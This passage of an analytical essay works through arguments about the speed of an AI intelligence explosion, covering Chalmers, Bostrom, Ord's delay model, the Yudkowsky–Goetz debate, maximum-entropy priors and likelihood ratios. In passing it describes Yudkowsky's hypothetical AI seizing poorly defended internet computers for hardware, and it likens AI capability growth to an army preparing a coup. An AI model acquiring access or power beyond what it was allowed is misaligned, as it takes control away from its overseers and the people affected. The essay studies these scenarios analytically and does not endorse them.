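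Chalmers described how this might fail. A 10 percent gain might allow only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, so the total gain would never be much more than 21 percent. He weakened the thesis to defend it against such doubts, requiring it to hold only for one class of AI systems and for a limited number of steps. He also acknowledged that it depends on how one measures intelligence, since an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic rescaling of the first.

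The thesis covers the size of each step but not how long it takes, which is the gap antigonus noticed in Good's argument. Chalmers therefore added a separate premise that these systems would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. If human-level AIs take two years to double computing speed, they then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. In the generation model this is the case g = 1 and h = 2, with a first generation of 24 months. Solomonoff left out rising costs, but the argument still holds if they rise somewhat. With g = 1.5, the total is eight years.

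Yudkowsky called the key quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI improves when it puts its mental work into better hardware and algorithms for itself. Like Chalmers's thesis, his comparison with a reactor depends on how long each step takes, which he addressed with the word "prompt". An improvement is prompt if the AI can reinvest it quickly, by rewriting its software or getting more existing computers, without first waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns so that observations could rule some curves out. The exponent r is a simple way to describe such a curve.

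Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, put time into his formula from the start. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise as AI neared human level, because investors would take notice. He expected it to rise further after what he called crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might fall, for example if an AI could suddenly read the whole internet or run on far more hardware. He concluded that a takeoff lasting between minutes and years was likely, though a slower one was possible.

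Constant recalcitrance in the formula is easy to misread. It means that each added unit of intelligence takes the same effort, so each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, which is rwallace's rule. Going from 1 to 2 takes one unit's worth of effort, and going from 2 to 4 takes two. If an AI does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth, and an explosion requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises.

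Bostrom considered the case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's power. Every doubling then requires the same resources, as in Solomonoff's example. He based this on the steady improvement of hardware and software, which made machines twice as capable every 18 months. According to a summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that faster hardware has brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising. But an explosion does not require recalcitrance to fall as fast as Bostrom supposed, because g can be well above 1 as long as it stays below h.

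Grace set Bostrom's argument out in ten steps and did not think it held. She thought its most controversial assumption was that, before crossover, fast progress would either become explosive by itself or bring crossover close. She asked how much a project's own output helps it. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spent half a percent of their working time searching, they would save only 0.05 percent of their time, and Google's next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, and in the generation model it keeps h close to 1 for most products. Crossover is much easier to imagine for an AI that can do nearly all of a researcher's job.

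### When feedback takes time

In the continuous equation, every improvement feeds back at once, but real improvements take time to design, build and put to use. Toby Ord worked out the effect of this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for the research organization Forethought.

Ord began with a model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of research labour, and δ a constant. In a theory by the economist Charles Jones,

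dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But if AI does the research, labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, L = C × A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β). If computing power is constant, growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

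This is the comparison of g and h in another form. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, so g = 2^β while h = 2. If β is below 1, growth can still explode even as ideas get harder to find. Ord pointed out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not its intelligence. He considered it something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself cleverer.

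In models of this type, all growth that is faster than exponential becomes infinite at some date. Ord called this singular growth and showed that faster-than-exponential growth is not always singular. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upward, so A becomes infinite at some date only if that integral is finite. The integral is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A, where A grows as an exponential of an exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had thought this form more plausible, because a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

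Such cases are rare among continuous equations but become normal once each trip around the feedback loop takes time. Ord compared this with a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume goes up in steps. He called the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it has any minimum above zero, only finitely many trips fit into a year. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total never becomes infinite, however large the gains.

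Ord's main theorem gives two conditions for singular growth. The times taken by successive trips around the loop must have a finite sum, and capability, A, must grow without limit as the trips continue. Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth trip takes 1/n of a year, the times have no finite sum, so growth is not singular even if each trip multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the sum is finite, and growth is singular even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

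The top row of the table meets both conditions if each of its generations is one trip around the loop. The generation times add up to 48 months, and speed keeps doubling. But Ord considered it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method might take decades to develop, and a better way of training models might take months. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the whole, so the gains would soon run out.

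Suppose no generation in the top row can take less than three months. The first five take as long as before, the other five take three months each, and the total rises from 45 months to about 52. Speed then keeps doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year, instead of becoming infinite after 48 months. Mathematically, the difference is as large as it could be, but for people living through the first ten generations, the only change is that they take about seven months longer.

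Ord found a path like this quite plausible. Growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time shrinks and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, now at a machine's pace, until capability nears some upper limit and levels off. Only the second phase, when growth accelerates, would be an intelligence explosion, so Ord can doubt singular growth without doubting an explosion. He added that AI would be dangerous even if it made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, because a decade of progress would then happen every year.

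Ord's results also limit what measurements can show, because whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole curve, including parts that nobody has reached, and a shortfall at one stage can be made up at another. For example, if an AI's capabilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on, they would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date, following roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. He still counted a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as some evidence against it.

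The choice of measure can also make progress look infinite even when a model's abilities remain limited. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Ord noted that this figure could go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Such a model might still be unable to learn on the job or have original ideas.

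### What the model leaves out

The generation model has no upper limit, but any real process has several. Ord listed limits to what even a perfect reasoner can work out, what silicon chips can do, how powerful neural networks can be and how much training data is available. A limit in the design of the first self-improving AI could stop the process much earlier than any of these. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but thought it unlikely that human brains were anywhere near the physical limits. So an explosion could be temporary and still go far beyond human ability.

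The cost factor may also rise as researchers use up the easy improvements. If g starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 with each generation, the first six generations take 12, 9, 7.2, 6.1, 5.5 and 5.2 months. The seventh takes as long as the sixth, and from the eighth onward they get longer again. The explosion has ended by then, but research is more than a hundred times as fast as at the start, and the first ten generations take less than six years in total. So the argument that r must eventually fall below 1 is probably right, but it can't be used to predict how far an explosion would get first.

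Inputs from outside the loop can keep growth going when self-improvement alone would fizzle. In the bottom row of the table, for example, g = 3 and r = 0.63. If investors double the AI researchers' computing power every year, and twice the computing power means twice as many equally good researchers, cumulative research ends up growing 1/(1 − r), or about 2.7, times as fast as computing power. It then doubles about every four and a half months. This growth is exponential and therefore not an explosion, but it is more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback.

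The AIs might also pay for the computers themselves. A commenter on Roth's post pointed out that in many economic models, output can go into either more machines or better technology, and growth can then become infinite even if research has strongly diminishing returns. This route needs factories, power and raw materials, so the commenter expected it to take years rather than weeks. A low r for software research therefore does not rule out an explosion in the economy as a whole.

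Finally, an AI may have to check that its successor will work as intended, a problem XiXiDu raised in the 2010 debate. If every AI had to prove that the next one would keep its goals, it might need huge simulations, and it would have to find the resources for them before it had the improvement that would make resources easy to get. He wondered whether there was an obstacle like the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

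Perplexed agreed that it would be very foolish for an AI to modify itself without proof, but thought the proof would be easy to check. Turing's result is about arbitrary programs, including ones so badly written that nobody can say what they do. Someone who writes a program for a purpose usually has reasons to believe that it works, and can turn them into a proof. A machine can then check the proof, which Perplexed called "an almost trivial task". A commenter called fiddlemath, who was writing a doctoral thesis on program verification, explained that proof-checking programs rely on a small core that people can inspect.

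Perplexed was right about checking, but somebody first has to state exactly what the proof should establish and then write it. Nobody has a formal definition of an AI that keeps its goals or is safe for people. Developers also train today's models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they can't readily list the reasons a model works.

How much checking slows the pace depends on who does it. If the AIs do it, the extra work is part of the research effort and raises g only if it grows faster than the rest of that effort. If people need three months to test each generation, the ten generations in the top row take 75 months instead of 45, and no later generation can take less than three months. That would slow progress substantially, but only for developers who wait for the results.

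## The argument that AI will not improve at a human pace

Self-improvement speeds up or slows down depending on how the cost factor g compares with the speed factor h, and in 2008 nobody had measured either. Yudkowsky thought that a forecaster with no other information should still expect AI to improve faster or slower than people find natural, because the speeds they find natural are only a small part of the possible range.

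### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky explained this style of argument in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson. He had seen a news story about a lottery in Australia, in which a reporter asked a man about his odds of winning. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, since either he would win or he wouldn't. The man was using the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to think any of them more likely than the others. He applied it to "win" and "not win", when he should have applied it to the millions of possible combinations of balls, only one of which would win.

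"You won't win the lottery" is an antiprediction. The man might well object that nobody can prove he will lose. But the claim needs no special evidence, because it only says that the outcome will fall outside a tiny part of the range, which looked large to him because he was thinking about it. (XiXiDu's later use of the word, for any denial of a prediction, drops this condition.)

Yudkowsky's other example was aliens on television, most of whom have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. He antipredicted that real aliens would not look human and would have no sense of humour. One commenter was less sure about the humour, arguing that useful traits tend to evolve repeatedly, so other minds may well share some of ours. Another replied that evolution could solve the same problems in many other ways, and that a solitary creature would have no use for jokes.

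That exchange exposes a weakness of antipredictions. The human part of a range may be small, but some process may steer outcomes into it. A lottery machine does not favor any combination of balls, but evolution may favor some traits, and an industry run by people may favor some speeds.

### From the Planck time to the age of the universe

Most people would be startled if an AI went from below human ability to far above it within a week. Yudkowsky pointed out that a week is about 10^49 Planck times, where a Planck time is roughly the shortest interval that has a meaning in current physics. On a logarithmic scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, there is nothing special about the durations that matter to humans, whose neurons fire at most 200 times a second.

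He then counted in computer operations. Suppose the AI runs on 2 GHz processors, each of which does two billion operations a second, one after another. If such an AI takes off at all, he argued, it will probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the region in between is not a very wide target. In ordinary time, the two limits are

10^15 / (2 × 10^9 per second) = 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days,

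10^19 / (2 × 10^9 per second) = 5 billion seconds, or about 158 years.

So takeoff should last less than a week or more than a century. He added that an AI in the slow group would hardly matter, since a faster one would overtake it. That last step assumes that AIs differ a lot in how quickly they can improve. If they all face the same main obstacle, such as slow experiments, the fastest may not be far ahead of the rest.

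Yudkowsky himself called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story", and working through the numbers shows why. The scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe covers about 61 powers of ten, and four of them lie between 6 days and 158 years. If every power of ten is equally likely, takeoff has a 7 percent chance of falling in that range, an 80 percent chance of being faster and a 13 percent chance of being slower. But 34 of the 61 powers of ten are shorter than half a nanosecond, the time a 2 GHz processor needs for one operation. More than half of the probability therefore goes to takeoffs that end before the processor could complete one operation.

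Without those impossible cases, 27 powers of ten remain, and the chance of landing between 6 days and 158 years rises to 15 percent. For someone who is sure that takeoff will last between a day and a thousand years, fewer than six powers of ten remain, and the supposedly narrow target covers 72 percent of that range.

The definition on LessWrong's wiki uses a more careful example. Someone who has no idea where a process's duration falls on a logarithmic scale from nanoseconds to centuries should think it very unlikely to take one to three years. If the scale ends at 500 years, the chance is about 2.5 percent. This result depends less on the ends of the scale, since even on a scale from a day to a thousand years the chance is only 9 percent. But one to three days is just as unlikely, as is any other interval on the scale whose end is three times its beginning. This is a good reason to distrust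 precise forecasts, including those of a very fast takeoff.

Besides relying on the scale, Yudkowsky offered three arguments for a fast takeoff: computers would be doing the research that improves computers, a modest change in brain design had made humans far more powerful than chimpanzees, and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much hardware. He felt slightly more comfortable with an antiprediction when several separate arguments supported it, any one of which might be enough. If these three were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of being right, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one was right. But they are not independent, because all three become weaker if research costs rise steeply enough.

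### Stall or run away

Yudkowsky gave his main reason for expecting one extreme or the other in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), another post from the debate. He began with the example of a bond that pays the same interest every year. If the investor spends the interest, the total received grows linearly (y = mt), but if the investor uses it to buy more bonds, growth is exponential (dy/dt = my). A self-improving AI reinvests in more than one way, by improving its knowledge, its methods of finding knowledge and the design of the mind that uses both.

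He argued that when a whole chain of such processes feeds back into itself, either the improvements fail to produce further improvements and the process stops, or it accelerates rapidly. Steady progress would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" to get through what he called the soft takeoff keyhole. This is the narrow-window argument. He did not think the fairly steady growth produced by evolution and human research was a guide to AI, because natural selection and the human brain had themselves stayed roughly the same throughout.

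In the generation model, growth is steady only if g equals h, and if g can take any value in a range, the chance that it exactly equals h is zero. Yudkowsky was right to that extent. But he also wanted to rule out a human pace, which is a much weaker condition than steady growth, because generations can get somewhat shorter or longer each time and still take months or years.

He had further reasons to doubt that progress would be smooth. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needed fifty years to make the improvements it had already thought of. It might then take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the gain would be large, and every later improvement would benefit from the extra hardware. He expected another jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough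 to rewrite a standard textbook. He argued that diminishing returns could cancel out these jumps only if they had irregularities in exactly the right places. He also wondered why the easy gains should run out at or before the human level rather than far above it.

The example of the fifty-year plan does not support his argument very well. An AI working ten times as fast would finish the plan in five years. Both fifty years and five years fall within the range he had called a small target, which runs from 6 days to 158 years. Progress might accelerate after those five years, but people would have had years to notice.

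One reader of the post made the more basic objection that the growth rate m in the equation dy/dt = my can have any value, and no particular value separates a slow takeoff from a fast one. The doubling time is ln 2/m, which is 69 years if m is 1 percent a year, about eight months if m is 100 percent, and two and a half days if m is 10,000 percent.

*Why AI may not foom*, a later LessWrong post, tried to estimate the rate of improvement. In its scenario, an AI becomes as capable as all the world's AI researchers together in 2080, after 80 years of research. The AI then adds a year's worth of research each year to the existing 80, a growth rate of 1.25 percent. At that rate, the quality of its software takes more than fifty years to double, even though the AI uses every gain in its own research.

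The weak point is the assumption that all 80 years of research counted equally. If research effort had been doubling every five years, all 80 years would amount to about seven years of work at the 2080 pace. The software would then double in about five years rather than fifty. So the same reasoning can lead to a slow takeoff or a fairly fast one, depending on how quickly research effort was growing when machines took over the research.

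### Goetz's objections

Phil Goetz, a commenter who had designed software for sharing code between AI programs, was the most persistent critic of the narrow-window argument in 2008. He understood the intuition but found it convincing only if the process had no negative feedback, meaning no mechanism that resists growth more strongly as growth speeds up.

Nuclear power stations illustrate his point well, although he did not use the example. A reactor runs for months at a time with each neutron leading to almost exactly one more. This is a very narrow target, but the operators hit it by moving control rods, and in most designs the reaction also weakens by itself as the fuel gets hotter. Somebody who considered only the size of the target would wrongly conclude that the reaction in every reactor must die out or run out of control.

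It is less clear what would regulate AI research in this way. A shortage of computers for experiments might slow it, but a shortage can also stop growth or delay it for a while. Goetz suggested that an AI might discover new pursuits that absorbed much of its effort, as civilizations have. He also thought that both societies and AIs grow more complex until they can barely understand their own problems. He later conceded that an AI would probably spend much of its effort on research at first, so the new pursuits might come too late to make a difference to people.

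Goetz argued separately that knowledge speeds its own growth only when it keeps spreading into new fields. Within a single field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, returns are logarithmic, so constant progress takes exponentially growing resources. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had written about this in the 1970s and 1980s. Goetz concluded that an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would get only logarithmic returns, which would rule out an explosion. But chips are a poor example, because chipmakers' growing budgets bought a constant percentage improvement. That relationship is a power law, which leaves an explosion possible.

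Goetz had a better argument about the beginning of the process. He said that people will do all the work of improving AI, possibly for many years, until it becomes very intelligent, and that even then it will depend for a time on the human economy for parts. He questioned only what would happen in the first year or decade, and he complained that the two sides were talking past each other. He would say that the rise to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and Yudkowsky would answer that self-improvement must eventually become much faster, although both claims can be true.

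This objection gives a reason, missing from the antiprediction, to expect the process to start within the human range. If machines take over research gradually, then by the time they do most of it, progress will be about as fast as people and machines together had already made it. It could start at a very different speed only if AI made a sudden leap. Yudkowsky expected such leaps, so his argument about timescales depends on his other arguments for them.

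Goetz also wanted to see equations with specific numbers. Yudkowsky had written that discrete jumps, bottlenecks and sudden insights made it impossible to predict the course of a takeoff mathematically. Goetz replied that Yudkowsky should then admit he did not know what would happen, and that he had no right to call a soft takeoff unlikely or to say that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months.

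Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems. Astronomers might be unable to predict the asteroid Apophis's exact path, but could still estimate the size of the keyhole, a small region of space that it must pass through to hit Earth. Similarly, most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for life, so one can guess that a given place is unlivable without forecasting its temperature. From a human point of view, he wrote, an AI will be "either so slow as to be bottlenecked, or so fast as to be FOOM", and put that way, the prediction is not very radical.

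Yudkowsky was right that one can judge the chance of hitting a target without predicting the path, as people do when they refuse to buy a lottery ticket. But that chance depends on how widely the possible paths are spread, as well as on the size of the target. To calculate the chance that the asteroid Apophis will pass through a keyhole, astronomers also need its measured orbit and the errors in those measurements. The temperature example leaves out the same kind of information. A random point in space is almost certainly unlivable, but a random point inside a house is almost certainly livable because people heat houses. Yudkowsky had an opinion about the size of the target for AI, but no measurement of the spread.

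Goetz's remaining complaint was that Yudkowsky kept showing that foom was possible and treated this as proof that it was inevitable. The difference matters because even a planner who is 90 percent confident in the narrow-window argument has to protect people's chances of survival in case it is wrong. Goetz imagined a deadly situation with a 90 percent chance of happening and a survivable one with a 10 percent chance. A strategy that gives people a 1 percent chance of surviving the deadly situation raises their overall chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points. If the strategy also makes the survivable situation deadly, that lowers their overall chance by 10 points.

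### Go, and models that come out smooth

The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* collects Yudkowsky's statements of the argument, including a later defence. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. While the first game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be most surprised if the winner took only three of the five games. DeepMind had chosen the date in advance, so it would have been odd if the program had made exactly enough progress for an even match. He thought that human-level skill covers a small range, and that AI had been level with the best Go players for about a week that January.

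AlphaGo won 4–1, which fits his view but is weak evidence for it, because two equally strong players would also finish 4–1 or 5–0 in three out of eight such matches. The week in January was a guess.

Chess shows that machines can take much longer to cross the human range, even if that range is small compared with everything that is possible. A decent club player has an Elo rating of around 1,500 and a world champion around 2,800. On Thompson and colleagues' fitted line, that 1,300-point difference corresponds to about 18 doublings of computing power, which would take 27 years at one doubling every 18 months.

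As a possible counterargument, the wiki page links to an answer by Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), an online question session. Asked whether takeoff would be continuous or discontinuous, he said he didn't know. When he made "fake mathematical models" of AI progress, most of them looked continuous. AI Impacts, a research group, had also moved him toward expecting continuity by cataloguing technologies whose efficiency had not jumped. But he sometimes felt that something has to "click" before a system becomes smart in an important way.

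It is easy to see why simple models come out smooth. Suppose people improve AI by a fixed amount u every year, and AI adds an amount proportional to its own quality, a. Then

da/dt = u + ka,

and if a starts at zero, a = (u/k)(e^(kt) − 1). At first the curve is almost a straight line, since people do nearly all the work, and later it is almost a pure exponential. AI contributes as much as people do at time t = ln 2/k, but nothing special happens on that day. With k at 10 percent a year, it comes after about seven years.

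Smooth growth can still be fast. If k is 10,000 percent a year, the curve has the same shape, and AI catches up with people after two and a half days. Shlegeris's answer is evidence against a jump, but it is little evidence of whether AI will improve at a human pace. He also gave an example of how smooth growth can have sudden effects. An army planning a coup may get a little stronger every day, but the president stays in control until the army is strong enough to act.

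### Equal ignorance about different things

The idea behind antipredictions comes from a rule for handling ignorance. A prior is the set of probabilities that somebody assigns before looking at the evidence, and its entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

H = −Σ p ln p.

With three possible outcomes, equal probabilities give an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. Probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼ give 1.04, and certainty gives 0. Under the maximum entropy principle, one chooses the most even distribution that agrees with what one knows. If one knows only the list of outcomes, each gets the same probability, so the principle of indifference is a special case. An antiprediction sounds startling but is close to a maximum-entropy prior.

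The result depends on how one lists the outcomes, a problem known as Bertrand's paradox. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald 2000) gives a simple example in which a quantity can be 1, 2 or 3. Mr. X can tell all three values apart, so he gives each a probability of one third. Mrs. Y can only tell whether the value is 1 or something else, so she gives 1 a probability of one half. Neither has any information about which value is likelier, but they assign different probabilities to the same outcome.

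The man in the Australian news story was in Mrs. Y's position, with millions of combinations in the "something else" group. The principle of indifference alone cannot show that he was wrong, because he applied it too. He was wrong because the lottery machine mixes the balls in a way that favors none of them, which makes the combinations the right things to count. Grünwald stressed that the paradox is a problem only where no natural way of counting exists. A die has one, because its six faces are similar. Takeoff speed has no equivalent of faces or balls, so someone who knows nothing about it could be indifferent between years, powers of ten or values of the cost factor.

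Grünwald also proposed thinking of maximum-entropy priors as strategies in a game. Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. The maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the expected penalty in the worst case. Such a distribution can be a sensible guess for some predictions and a bad one for others, and he thought it might be better to regard it as wrong but useful. On this view, someone who adopts a maximum-entropy prior over takeoff speeds may be making a cautious bet without having learned anything about AI.

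### One question with three answers

The generation model shows how much the choice affects the probability that ten doublings of research speed take between 2 and 100 years in total, roughly the range in which people could follow the process and might live to see the end. As before, the first doubling takes 12 months.

The total in years is 1 + q + q² + … + q⁹, where q = g/2. It is almost exactly 2 when g is 1, and it is 100 when g is about 2.95, which corresponds to a returns exponent r of 0.64. The table gives the answers of three forecasters, each completely ignorant about a different quantity. The last column is the chance of an explosion, which in this model means a total below ten years.

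| What the forecaster treats as equally likely | Under 2 years | 2 to 100 years | Over 100 years | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values of r from 0 to 2 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| All values of g from 1 to 10 | 0% | 22% | 78% | 11% |
| All powers of ten for the total, from the Planck time to the age of the universe | 84% | 3% | 13% | 85% |

So, depending on the forecaster, the human range is either by far the most likely outcome or a remote possibility, although none of the forecasters has evidence that the others lack. The forecasters who start from r and g even use the same model, in which each quantity determines the other. They disagree because equal steps in r do not correspond to equal steps in g. Values of r between 1 and 2 make up half of the first forecaster's range, but they correspond to values of g between 1.41 and 2, a small part of the second's. Values of g between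 4 and 10 make up two thirds of the second forecaster's range, but they correspond to values of r between only 0.3 and 0.5.

The forecaster who spreads probability evenly over powers of ten, from the Planck time upward, gives 84 percent to totals under two years. In the model, the first generation takes a year. If every generation needs the same amount of research, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, each takes half as long as the last and the total stays just under two years. To finish sooner, each generation would have to need less research than the one before. That could happen for a while if one discovery makes the next ones easier, as in the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind. But a forecaster who knows how long the first generation takes already knows a good deal about the total, and should no longer spread probability so evenly.

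The window is also wider than the word "keyhole" suggests. At its lower edge, the tenth generation takes as much research as the first, and at its upper edge it takes about 17,000 times as much. The window narrows as the process gets longer. For thirty doublings, which make research a billion times as fast, g has to stay below about 2.15 for the total time to remain under a century. The chance of landing in the window then drops from 68 to 55 percent for the forecaster who starts from r, and from 22 to 13 percent for the one who starts from g.

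An explosion can still land in the window. Explosions that take between about three and ten years in total account for 50 of the 68 percentage points in the top row. With r = 2, for example, the ten generations take 3.3 years, but the last takes only 16 days. Goetz would be right that the process began at a human pace and took years, but Yudkowsky would be right that it did not stay at that pace.

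A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* defended a more modest version of Yudkowsky's argument, which concludes only that there is no prior reason to expect a self-improving AI to advance at a rate people can react to. The table supports this version, since none of its rows gives a human pace special status. But the table also gives little reason to think such a pace is unlikely.

Information about the first generation would help more than a better way of expressing ignorance. If that generation took one month rather than twelve, the forecaster who starts from r would lower the probability of a total between 2 and 100 years from 68 percent to 16, and would give a 60 percent probability to a total of less than two years. The forecaster who starts from g would lower the probability of the 2-to-100-year range only from 22 percent to 19, because most of the values on that list require so much research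 that a faster start makes little difference.

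## Whether the opposing predictions cancel

Most people who follow the debate about an intelligence explosion have no measurement of r and no good reason to prefer one prior over another, so they have to rely on other people's arguments. XiXiDu thought in 2010 that a bystander who hears a prediction and then its denial knows no more than before.

### The exchange between XiXiDu and Nesov

The exchange began when Yudkowsky called it a bare assertion that no jump like the one from chimpanzee to human could happen again. XiXiDu replied that the opposite claim had no support either. He then made what he called an antiprediction, that humans are on an equal footing with any other intelligence that can master abstract reasoning, except perhaps in speed and in overcoming bias.

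This claim is a plain denial, unlike the lottery antiprediction. It rules out every kind of reasoning better than human reasoning, so it needs evidence of its own.

Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that people have no duty to disprove others' arguments. They can reject an argument because it doesn't convince them, and they can be right to do so even if their own belief is false and rests on bad reasons. So Yudkowsky could reject rwallace's claim without proving the opposite.

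XiXiDu had read Yudkowsky differently. He thought rwallace had claimed A and Yudkowsky had answered that A was a bare assertion and therefore false. XiXiDu replied that "not A" was also a bare assertion, so the truth of A was unknown again. He also gave a reason to doubt that an AI could improve itself by rewriting its own code, which was that this might need more self-knowledge than any mind has the resources for. If so, the next AI would take double the resources, as rwallace had argued, and the two predictions would again cancel.

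He accepted Nesov's point about two people arguing with each other, but thought that a third party who knew nothing beyond the debate would hear a prediction and its denial, and could draw no conclusion. Nesov answered that the two do not cancel, because "they both lack convincing power" and are equally irrelevant.

XiXiDu's last argument was that every argument has some power to convince, however small. He reasoned that a bystander who hears an argument that an event Z will happen, and finds it unconvincing, still learns that somebody was confident enough to make it, perhaps for reasons left unstated. The bystander should therefore think Z slightly more likely. An equally unconvincing argument from the other side then brings the estimate back down. Nesov replied that a listener might think an argument offered for Z actually counts against it. He promised a fuller answer, but the exchange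 stopped there.

### What it takes for arguments to cancel

Likelihood ratios settle most of this dispute. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update, one multiplies the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A bystander who starts at even odds and hears evidence that favors a claim 3 to 1 moves to odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Equally strong evidence against the claim brings the odds back to even. If the opposing evidence is only 2 to 1, the odds end up at 3 to 2, or 60 percent. So opposing arguments cancel only if they are equally strong, and two people can contradict each other with arguments of unequal strength.

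When arguments do cancel, the bystander returns to whatever they believed beforehand, whether that was 10 percent confidence in a claim or 90 percent. XiXiDu was therefore mistaken to write as though cancelling made the truth of the claim unknown.

He was right that an unsupported assertion can be evidence. Suppose people with Yudkowsky's knowledge would predict another jump 60 percent of the time if one were coming and 50 percent of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so hearing the prediction moves a bystander from 50 percent to about 55. But the same reasoning undermines XiXiDu's own example. XiXiDu said he made his denial to show that anyone could match one bare assertion with another, not to take sides. He would have made it just as readily if another jump were coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the bystander should stay at about 55 percent.

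Nesov was right that an argument can count against its conclusion. Suppose people defending true claims offer a weak argument 20 percent of the time and a strong one otherwise, while people defending false claims offer a weak one 70 percent of the time. A weak argument then has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 7, which lowers a bystander's probability for the claim from 50 percent to 22 percent, however confident the speaker sounds.

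How much weight a speaker's confidence deserves also depends on what the speaker stands to gain. rwallace, who worked on AI, said that belief in foom had once flattered him because he could see himself as a potential superhero. People seldom give up a flattering belief without a reason, so his change of mind is better evidence than an ordinary assertion. But he was still building AI, which also gave him a motive to think it harmless. wedrifid doubted that this position encouraged neutral judgement. He added that rwallace was no expert on recursive self-improvement, and JoshuaZ remarked that perhaps nobody was.

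Multiplying likelihood ratios also requires independent sources, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, what one source says doesn't help us predict what another says. Three commenters who each bring separate evidence of 3 to 1 provide 27 to 1 together, enough to move a bystander from even odds to 96 percent. If two of them are only repeating what the third told them, the total is still 3 to 1, and one equally good argument on the other side cancels all three. Several people in the 2010 thread supported their comments with links to Yudkowsky's earlier posts, so a bystander who treated each comment as separate evidence would have counted some of his reasoning several times. XiXiDu mentioned that Yudkowsky's comment already had a score of 16 when he replied to it. Those votes are weak evidence for the same reason, since they came from readers of a forum that Yudkowsky had founded.

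### No evidence and balanced evidence

A bystander may give a claim even odds because they have heard nothing about it, or because they have heard a great deal on both sides. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished such cases by the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion, which he called its weight. He held that new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the conclusion's probability. He wrote, metaphorically, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference.

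In his example, one urn contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and another contains them in an unknown proportion, with any ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but that conclusion has more weight where the proportion is known.

The difference appears when more balls are drawn. Suppose that every proportion in the unknown urn is equally likely and that each ball goes back after the draw. After one white ball, the probability that the next one is white rises from 50 to 67 percent. If a hundred earlier draws had produced fifty balls of each colour, one more white ball would raise it only to 50.5 percent. For the urn with known contents, it would stay at 50 percent.

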